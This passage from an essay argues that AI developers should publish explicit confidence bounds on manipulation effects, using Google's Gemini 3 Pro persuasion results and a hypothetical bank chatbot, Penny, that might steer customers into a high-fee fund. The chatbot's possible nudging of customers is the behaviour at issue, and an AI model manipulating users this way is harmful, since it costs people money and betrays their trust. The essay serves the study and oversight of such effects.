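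Better statistics won't solve these serious problems. But the usual alternative, a sentence such as "we found no evidence of manipulation", has the same problems and also leaves out the conditions and size of the study. Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro's efficacy was not significantly different from the old model's, which will probably reassure readers. They would ask for a larger study if they learned that the odds of a belief change may have more than tripled.

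So an explicit bound is often less reassuring than the vague statement it replaces, and critics can test it. If someone repeats Penny's study and finds an effect of 4 points, the bank has to explain the discrepancy. No later finding could contradict "we found no evidence", because that only reports what one team failed to find.

The case for certificates is weaker when developers can choose whether to publish them. If companies publish only when they pass, the public will see low upper bounds and won't hear about systems that failed or had inconclusive results. Regulators could prevent this by requiring every registered study to report its bound, whatever the result. They could also require even the shortest public version of the claim to name the comparison group, the people tested and the margin. For Penny, that version would be: "In an online panel of UK adults, fewer than 2 extra people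 in every 100 chose the high-fee fund after one conversation with Penny, compared with those who read a neutral page (95% confidence)." This is clumsy as advertising, but it lets customers see that Penny's effects over a year were not tested.
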